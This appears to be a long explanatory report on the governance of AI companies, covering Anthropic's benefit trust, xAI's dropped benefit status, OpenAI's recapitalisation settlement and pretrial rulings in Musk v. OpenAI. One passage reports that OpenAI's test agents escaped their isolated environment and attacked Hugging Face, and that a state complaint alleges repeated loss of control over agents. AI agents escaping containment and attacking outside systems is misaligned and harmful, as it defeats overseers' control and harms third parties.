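Christiano was a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None of the four current trustees has made a career in that field, though the prospectus lists AI safety first among the trust's areas of expertise. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can take expert advice, but they must know when to ask for it, and the company knows far more about its models than they do.

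Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, and the notice comes in advance, presumably so that the trust's directors can object. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. The right to notice does not itself give the trust a veto, but the trust can stop a decision if its directors vote against it, or if it replaces directors who will not. Both depend on the trust filling its seats.

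### Who can overrule the trustees

The main argument for the trust is that its members have nothing to gain from a rushed product, because they hold no equity in Anthropic. By contrast, many of the OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 were about to sell shares. But the trustees are not completely independent of Anthropic. Its board chose the first five, and the existing trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose new ones in consultation with the company.

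Critics have focused on how stockholders could override the trustees. Anthropic called the trust an experiment when introducing it, and described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic gave no percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Whether that is right depends on the threshold. If 60% of the votes were enough, a few large investors might be able to overrule the trustees, while at 95% almost any dissenting group could block the change.

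Loops found no clause in Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, that would let shareholders override the trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several share classes. Loops inferred that the override must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, to which the trust seemed to be a party, was also private and might have constrained the trust's choice of directors. For the first three years, the public therefore could not check the most important limit on the trust, so Anthropic's assurances about the trust's independence deserved less weight.

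*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, states that the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The general public, whose benefit is the trust's stated purpose, cannot enforce it, so the people who can sue the trustees for neglecting their duties are mostly those the trustees were meant to restrain.

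The public offering moved the power to overrule the trust towards insiders. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold stock with voting rights only where the law requires them. The founders' single Class F share can always outvote public shareholders in the general vote. Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, with no economic rights and votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Those votes matter more if, as Mowshowitz concluded, employees and founders can together overrule the trust.

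If the trust had filled its four seats and its directors wanted to dismiss Amodei for releasing a model too soon, they could outvote the other three directors. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote would not help him, because only the trust can remove the directors it elected. The founders would have to win over the employees and overrule the trust itself. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 but reversed a dismissal within days by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and, if Mowshowitz is right, would also have votes. The trust is therefore strongest when much of the staff agrees with it.

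The trust's position should improve as the founders leave. If the founders cannot agree on how to vote Class F, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, and the Class F share disappears once too few founders remain. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outside buyer to take over the shareholder-elected seats. If Class T reached a holder with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but protecting the mission would then depend on a shareholder willing to sue under section 367.

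Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust has power over its board. It uses the resulting exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the safety and risk committee in October 2026. The trust's appointees can therefore see safety decisions directly, though they still depend on management for most of their information.

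### xAI gives up its benefit status

CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records, that Musk's xAI had formed as a benefit corporation with a public mission in March 2023 and had ended that status by May 9, 2024, without announcing it publicly. At the time of the change, Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was before a California court.

Dropping public benefit status was not in itself illegal, since Nevada, like Delaware, lets shareholders vote to give it up. The change does not prove that xAI built its models differently afterward, but it does show that the status adds little when the people who control a company no longer want it. The public learned of the change more than a year later, after xAI had merged with the social network X. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an ordinary Texas corporation.

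The same step would be harder for Anthropic. Delaware law requires the board to propose such an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so a full set of trust directors could block it despite the founders' majority of the general vote. The trustees could not drop the mission alone either, because the founders could vote the amendment down. xAI had no outside body with comparable power over its board.

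## The attorneys general and OpenAI's recapitalisation, 2024 to 2026

xAI's owners could drop its public mission without asking anyone outside the company. OpenAI's investors had no such freedom, because a charity controlled the business. If the charity gave up that control improperly, the attorneys general of Delaware, where the founders had incorporated it, and California, where it has its headquarters, could go to court. They used that power to negotiate the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

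### What the law asks of a charity

Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, a statute on charitable trustees and fundraisers makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state charities that operate or hold property in the state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

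An attorney general reviewing such a deal mainly wants to ensure that the charity receives fair value for what it gives up and uses that value for its original purpose. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state made it endow two health foundations with about $3 billion.

Fair value was hard to establish for OpenAI. A controlling stake is worth more than the same number of ordinary shares because its owner can direct the company, and investors call the difference a control premium. But control of a company that hoped to build AGI had no market price. The charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and directing the company that builds it may serve that purpose better than any grants the charity could fund by selling control.

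### The first plan and Musk's bid

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. OpenAI published its plan on December 27. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business free of the charity's control. The charity would receive shares, valued by independent advisers, and hire staff for work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

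Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that the control premium was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for all the charity's assets. The board rejected the bid four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

The directors could lawfully refuse Musk's bid because a charity's board need not accept the highest offer if it reasonably believes that the buyer would serve the charity's purpose badly, and Musk owned a competitor. His lawyers had told a court that he would withdraw the bid if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped the conversion. OpenAI later asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk's attempts to block the restructuring, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk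 by California, Delaware* (2026) describes.

The bid by Musk's group is only a rough guide to price. It equalled 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in October 2024, but only 32% of the $300 billion valuation they accepted at the end of March 2025. Nobody found out whether the group would have completed the purchase, but the bid made it harder for the directors to justify giving up control for much less.

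### The objections and the retreat

Some objectors thought that no price would be enough for the charity's control of OpenAI. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, sent both attorneys general an open letter titled *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that the charity's control was the safeguard, because its directors owed their duty to the mission and the states could enforce that duty. The directors of an independent public benefit corporation would have to weigh profit as well as the mission, and only large shareholders could sue them over how they balanced the two. A charity that sold its control would have no authority to stop the release of a dangerous model, however much money it received.

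The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They recalled that the company's leaders had cited the charity's control to recruit staff who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Separately, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

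OpenAI had already dropped the central part of its plan when it sent that reply. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the charity would keep control of the new corporation. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and Taylor also credited talks with the two offices. The objectors supplied arguments, but the attorneys general probably had more influence on the decision because they could sue.

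The charity's share of the company was still undecided. In September, Taylor (2025) valued it at more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*. Public Citizen urged the states to reject that plan in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had in practice operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. On this view, the size of the charity's stake mattered little if the charity never used its authority.

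### The settlement of October 2025

California and OpenAI signed their memorandum on October 27, 2025. The next day Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The charity, through a management company | The new corporation's own board | The Foundation, which appoints that board |
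| The charity's financial interest | Profits above the investors' caps | Shares, in an amount to be set | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |

The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and also the power to remove them. The memorandum does not describe the removal power as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, but not for some Class B shares issued in acquisitions.

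OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance several interests, but under this rule OpenAI Group's board may not count the revenue it would lose by delaying a dangerous model. The rule applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. Nearly every release affects both safety and revenue, so the board could avoid much of the rule by classifying a decision as commercial.

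The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can order safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend the board's meetings and receives what its directors receive.

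Other terms deal with information and resources:

- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission every year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.
- Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
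- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California may hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to help review material transactions that require this notice.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can still decide to give up control by surrendering its Class N shares. The notice period gives the state time to go to court but does not give it a veto. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

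### What the Foundation received

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

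The Foundation's warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, gives it shares only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The number of shares increases as the price rises above that level, though OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant". A New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. Rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, added $26.8 billion.

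These sums look less generous beside what the charity gave up. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that it had held most of the claim on OpenAI's future profits, because everything above the investors' caps belonged to it. How much it lost depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Taking the caps as $250 billion in total, the low end of what an OpenAI representative testified, and leaving out the warrant, later share issues and the timing of payments, the comparison is:

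| Total profits OpenAI ever pays out | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI is a moderate success and much worse if it is an enormous one. If the caps had totalled $500 billion, the break-even point would be about $676 billion. The charity exchanged a claim on the gains from extreme success for money it could spend sooner. That exchange could be reasonable, but the caps were meant to give the public most of the gains if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich.

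No outside sale tested the price of the profit rights and powers that the charity surrendered. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and the Foundation had its own advisers, but neither her announcement nor OpenAI's put a figure on what the charity gave up. California's promise not to object relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the charity. Musk's bid equalled 32% of the March 2025 valuation, more than the Foundation's 26% stake, but it does not settle whether the price was fair, because he was asking the charity to sell everything, including control.

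### Dilution without loss of control

The Foundation's economic stake shrinks whenever OpenAI Group issues shares to others. If existing shares are worth *V* and the company sells new ones worth *I* at full price, a stake of *s* falls to *s* × *V*/(*V* + *I*). The last published figure was 26%, in October 2025, and later funding rounds have probably reduced it. In late 2026 OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

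The next table starts from 26% and treats the $1.25 trillion as the company's value before the new money. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Event | Company's value afterwards | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake | Directors it appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,250 billion | 26.0% | $325 billion | All |
| OpenAI raises $20 billion | $1,270 billion | 25.6% | $325 billion | All |
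| It then raises $130 billion in a public offering | $1,400 billion | 23.2% | $325 billion | All |
| Over many years, it doubles its number of shares at the same price | $2,800 billion | 11.6% | $325 billion | All |

The Foundation loses no money in this example because the buyers pay full price. Selling shares to pay for grants would also reduce its stake without affecting its right to appoint directors. However, as outsiders hold more shares, more of the cost of a cautious decision falls on people who did not choose the board, which gives them more reason to press the Foundation to give up its Class N shares.

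OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that in September the company ruled out listing that year, citing safety. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that grew out of the April 2025 letter, has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive a listing.

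### Whether the Foundation uses its control

Supporters emphasise that the charity stayed in charge. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company flexibility to compete. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he obtained ensured that charitable assets would serve "their intended purpose".

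The endowment is a large gain for the charity, which had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 the Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of an eventual $25 billion commitment. Not For Private Gain considers this slow, because $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets and the law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year.

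The nonprofit's control over the business is harder to judge. Weissman called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence. He testified in May 2026 that his committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had delayed others by asking questions, and that nobody had resisted. The committee therefore affects releases, although the public does not know which models it delayed or for how long.

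The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published a year after the settlement. In a vote on dismissing the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The settlement required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and the Foundation met that deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

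Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, had asked Bonta to investigate the contract. A personal stake does not make a contract unlawful if disinterested directors approve it on fair terms, but the settlement lets OpenAI Group's board decide which of its members count as independent.

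The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with the settlement, which gave the Foundation final authority over safety.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in the settlement. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed it was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as potentially breached, including the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission. These are critics' judgements, but the eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. For example, the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public.

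### Inquiries and a lawsuit in 2026

Outsiders who suspect a breach can do little except write to the attorneys general. The memorandum binds only California's attorney general and the charity, whose disputes under it go to a San Francisco court. OpenAI Group's larger shareholders might sue over its duties as a benefit corporation, but most of them would profit from less caution. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the settlement because of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He has grounds to do so under the memorandum if OpenAI withheld material facts or gave him inaccurate ones. Unwinding the recapitalisation would be much harder, since investors have put in money relying on it.

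The states began formal inquiries after a safety failure in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The safety committee had authority over testing as well as releases, but the public does not know whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the company's investigation.

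California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware served its own subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

In mid-November Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group, accusing them of misleading and endangering the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He alleges in the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that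 is true, the regular meetings promised in the settlement had not given the state the information it wanted.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. He can therefore seek penalties and a court order without proving that OpenAI broke the 2025 settlement or that the Foundation's directors neglected their mission. Any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of charitable funds. The memorandum reserves all the attorney general's rights, so he could still bring a separate claim over the charity's conduct.

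## Rulings before trial in Musk v. OpenAI, 2024 to January 2026

The attorneys general could challenge OpenAI's restructuring because enforcing charitable purposes is their job, but Elon Musk, a donor, first had to show that he had the right to sue. That question remained at issue from his first complaint in February 2024 until January 2026, when Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, sent his main claims to a jury.

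### When a donor can sue a charity

People who give money to a charity without conditions normally keep no right to control how the charity spends it. The money is no longer theirs, so they normally cannot sue if the charity misuses it. The people meant to benefit are usually too large and vague a group to sue either, which leaves only the attorney general to do so. This rule protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors but weakens enforcement.

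California allows some exceptions. Section 5142 of its Corporations Code, as OpenAI described it in an October 2025 motion, lets these people sue over a charity's breach of trust, besides the attorney general:

- the charity itself, or one of its officers or directors;
- someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back;
- someone with the attorney general's permission to sue, known as relator status.

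California judges also allow anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust to sue over it. The leading case concerned a college of osteopathic medicine in Los Angeles, whose trustees began turning it into an ordinary medical school in 1961. Three outvoted trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the change, found no harm to the public interest and refused them permission to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Traynor wrote for the California Supreme Court that they could sue anyway. He added that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public.

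Both sides in Musk's case relied on *Holt*. Traynor wrote that donors who direct their gifts to a particular purpose have their own interest in how a charity uses those gifts. But no donor was a party to *Holt*, so this remark did not bind later courts. Traynor also repeated an older rule that only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a right to recover the property may object to its use.

A donor did win the right to sue over a $1 million gift made to the UCLA Foundation in 2000 for a professorship in heart surgery. The signed agreement specified who could hold the post and required that the money go to another University of California campus if UCLA broke the terms. The donor later alleged that UCLA had appointed an unqualified person. Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, held for the Court of Appeal that the agreement was a conditional contract,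 which the donor could enforce. She added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a charitable trust.

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a sign that the giver intended to create a trust. A court can enforce a trustee's duty to carry out the donor's wishes. If the recipient of a conditional gift breaks its terms, he may have to give it up, but no court will order him to carry out those wishes. When the wording is unclear, California courts prefer to find a trust, because forfeiture is harsh and most donors want the charitable work done. Musk had no signed agreement like the one in the UCLA case and disclaimed any right to get his money back, so he needed to prove a trust.

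### From state court to 26 federal claims

Musk sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and withdrew the case on June 11, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court on August 5. By November 14 he had expanded the complaint to 26 claims, including breach of contract, fraud, racketeering and antitrust violations.

Musk's company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, joined him as plaintiffs. The defendants included Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its affiliates, Microsoft, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk also named Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant because Bonta had not answered requests to join the case as a plaintiff.

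On November 29, Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2024), asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from taking certain steps before trial. To obtain one, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts in California's federal circuit may let a strong showing on one point make up for a weaker one on another.

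At the hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust". The judge replied that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake", Fortune (2025) reported.

### The order of March 2025

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four of the plaintiffs' requests in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* on March 4, 2025.

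| What the plaintiffs wanted to stop | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| Agreements to keep OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals | xAI relied on three news articles, had no statement from an investor to confirm them, and had raised more than $11 billion itself |
| Overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft | Hoffman and a Microsoft observer had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs made this claim |
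| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, or transfers of its important assets | Whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust was a "toss-up" |
| OpenAI's dealings with businesses in which a defendant had a financial interest | Musk and Zilis were no longer members, directors or officers of OpenAI, and the attorney general had not given them permission to sue |

The third request was central to the dispute. Musk had no gift document, so he relied on emails with the other founders. In June 2015, for example, Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all." OpenAI argued that there was no evidence it had sought his money on such terms. The judge rejected that argument and called the emails "highly suggestive", but she also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit business himself. She concluded that he had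 not shown he was likely to win.

Her view of the other three tests depended on whether a trust existed. If it did, she wrote, stopping a breach would serve the public interest. Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so making them wait would not be unfair, provided the case moved quickly. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company does irreparable harm. But in a footnote, she wrote that Musk's own $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

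The judge offered to try the conversion claim in autumn 2025 because of the public interest and the potential for harm. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

Commentators disagreed about why the judge denied the injunction. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, took her to mean that an injunction would have been justified if Musk had clearly had standing. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford thought she saw a possible charitable trust but needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The order supports Grundfest. The judge doubted whether Musk had created a trust, but in a footnote she accepted his standing for the purposes of the motion, citing a "modern trend" towards letting those who create a trust enforce it.

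That doubt left the attorneys general in a stronger position than Musk. OpenAI itself later cited *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), in which California's Supreme Court held that the purposes in a charity's founding documents bind all its assets. An attorney general could therefore enforce those purposes without proving that any donor had attached terms to a gift.

### OpenAI asks for a ruling without a trial

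In April 2025 the judge split the case, putting the claims about Musk's donations first and leaving most of the competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. By October she had dismissed half of the original claims against OpenAI, including express breach of contract, racketeering and self-dealing. Bonta's office had also refused Musk permission to sue as a relator. On October 9 Musk dropped his claim that the founders' dealings amounted to an implied contract and pursued unjust enrichment instead.

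Eight days later, OpenAI asked for summary judgment on the four claims that remained against it in the first phase. A judge grants summary judgment when the important facts are not in genuine dispute and the law requires one side to win. The judge in this case had to read the evidence in favour of Musk, who opposed the motion. At the hearing on January 7, 2026, she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised not to convert OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

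She denied OpenAI's motion in full on January 15, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She decided that Musk was entitled to try to prove that a charitable trust existed and had been broken, and that a reasonable jury could side with him on the evidence. She did not find that either claim was true.

### Whether Musk had standing

OpenAI's first argument was that Musk had never given it the cash. It said he had given up ownership of the money, in return for a tax deduction, when he paid it to Y Combinator's charity and to donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. OpenAI knew of no case in which a court had let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that eventually received the money.

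It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue his fund for charging excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers saw three differences:

- Pinkert sued the fund itself over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the final recipient for breaking the terms of a gift.
- Pinkert had kept no right to advise on the money that paid the fees. Musk had kept the right to advise where his donations went, and had used it to direct them to OpenAI.
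- The trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished that case from one in which a donor attaches restrictions to a gift, as Musk said he had.

She added that if using an intermediary ended a donor's rights, a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce. This concern is practical because many large donors give through intermediary funds. But she said little about OpenAI's related argument that Vanguard, Fidelity and Y Combinator owned the money when OpenAI received it, so any trust would be theirs. In a footnote, she simply treated Musk as the person who created the trust.

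OpenAI next argued that even a direct donor could not sue in California without a right to get the money back. The dispute depended on the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute. The 1959 second edition expressly barred the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from suing to enforce a charitable trust. The relevant volume of the third edition, published in 2012, lists the settlor among those who may sue.

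OpenAI said that no California court had adopted this change and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers answered that *Holt* had made the *Restatement* part of California's trust law and that the state's courts now consult the newer edition. She also relied on the UCLA case, which OpenAI dismissed as being about a contract under which the money would revert if UCLA broke the terms. She pointed out that the money would have gone to another campus, not back to the donor.

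She was right about where the money would go, but the precedent is weaker than her ruling suggests. The UCLA donor had a detailed signed agreement, and Vogel decided the case on the contract before adding her view about trusts. A higher court could reasonably disagree about donors who have only emails, and a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

OpenAI also argued that section 5142 covers only charities incorporated in California, and its charity was incorporated in Delaware. The judge rejected this because the charity had built its assets and done most of its work in California, where the alleged breach also took place. Incorporating elsewhere therefore may not protect a California-based charity from donors' suits in that state.

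### What could show a specific purpose

Standing would help Musk only if his gifts had created a trust. Under the *Restatement*, a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that its technology be open source.

OpenAI replied that these terms repeated the public commitments it had made to everyone. Its tax returns and audited accounts reported no donations with such restrictions, and Musk had access to them but did not object. The funds that passed on his money had not attached terms of their own either. His advice and reputation could not create a trust, which requires property. He had also given Tesla cars, but OpenAI had passed them to the four employees he chose.

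The judge saw no rule that a donor's purpose must go beyond what the charity already does. For example, she said, a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. A jury could therefore find a specific purpose from the founders' emails and Musk's testimony, or decide from the accounts and the missing paperwork that he had only supported OpenAI's general mission.

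Her hospital example is imperfect because a hospital also treats patients, so a gift for research limits only how it may spend that money. Musk's terms would govern the whole organisation, however small his share of its funding. If such terms are enforceable, one donor could block a change that the directors and other donors want, even though the courts have tried to protect charities from such disputes. But the founders sought his money while promising a nonprofit, and OpenAI's reading would leave enforcement of that promise to the attorneys general.

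### Fraud, unjust enrichment and Microsoft's role

Musk's fraud claim rested on assurances he received in 2017 that Altman and Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit. OpenAI said the assurances expressed feelings rather than facts, and that Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts a month before he heard them. Musk had also testified that he already suspected he was being "swindled".

Gonzalez Rogers replied that a promise is a false statement if the person making it does not intend to keep it. A jury could find that Brockman had no such intention from his private notes, in which he wrote that professing commitment to the nonprofit could prove "a lie". Musk had also kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, which suggested that he might have believed the assurances. But those later payments came to just under $10 million, so most of his contributions to OpenAI came before the assurances.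 The judge said the timing might affect damages or the deadline for suing, but did not defeat the claim.

The judge dealt with the other claims more briefly. Constructive fraud means misleading someone to whom one owes a duty of loyalty. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires its return.

| Claim | Main argument against it | The judge's answer | Outcome |
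|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive fraud, against OpenAI | It owed Musk no such duty without an enforceable trust | The trust claim was going to trial | Trial |
| Unjust enrichment, against OpenAI | Musk never expected payment for his gifts | That rule covers services, not donations | Trial |
| Interference with a contract, against Microsoft | Musk had dropped his own contract claim | He conceded the point | Dismissed |
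| Unjust enrichment, against Microsoft | It duplicated the claim for helping OpenAI | Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly | Dismissed |
| Helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, against Microsoft | Microsoft did not know of any duty to Musk | A jury could infer that it did | Trial |

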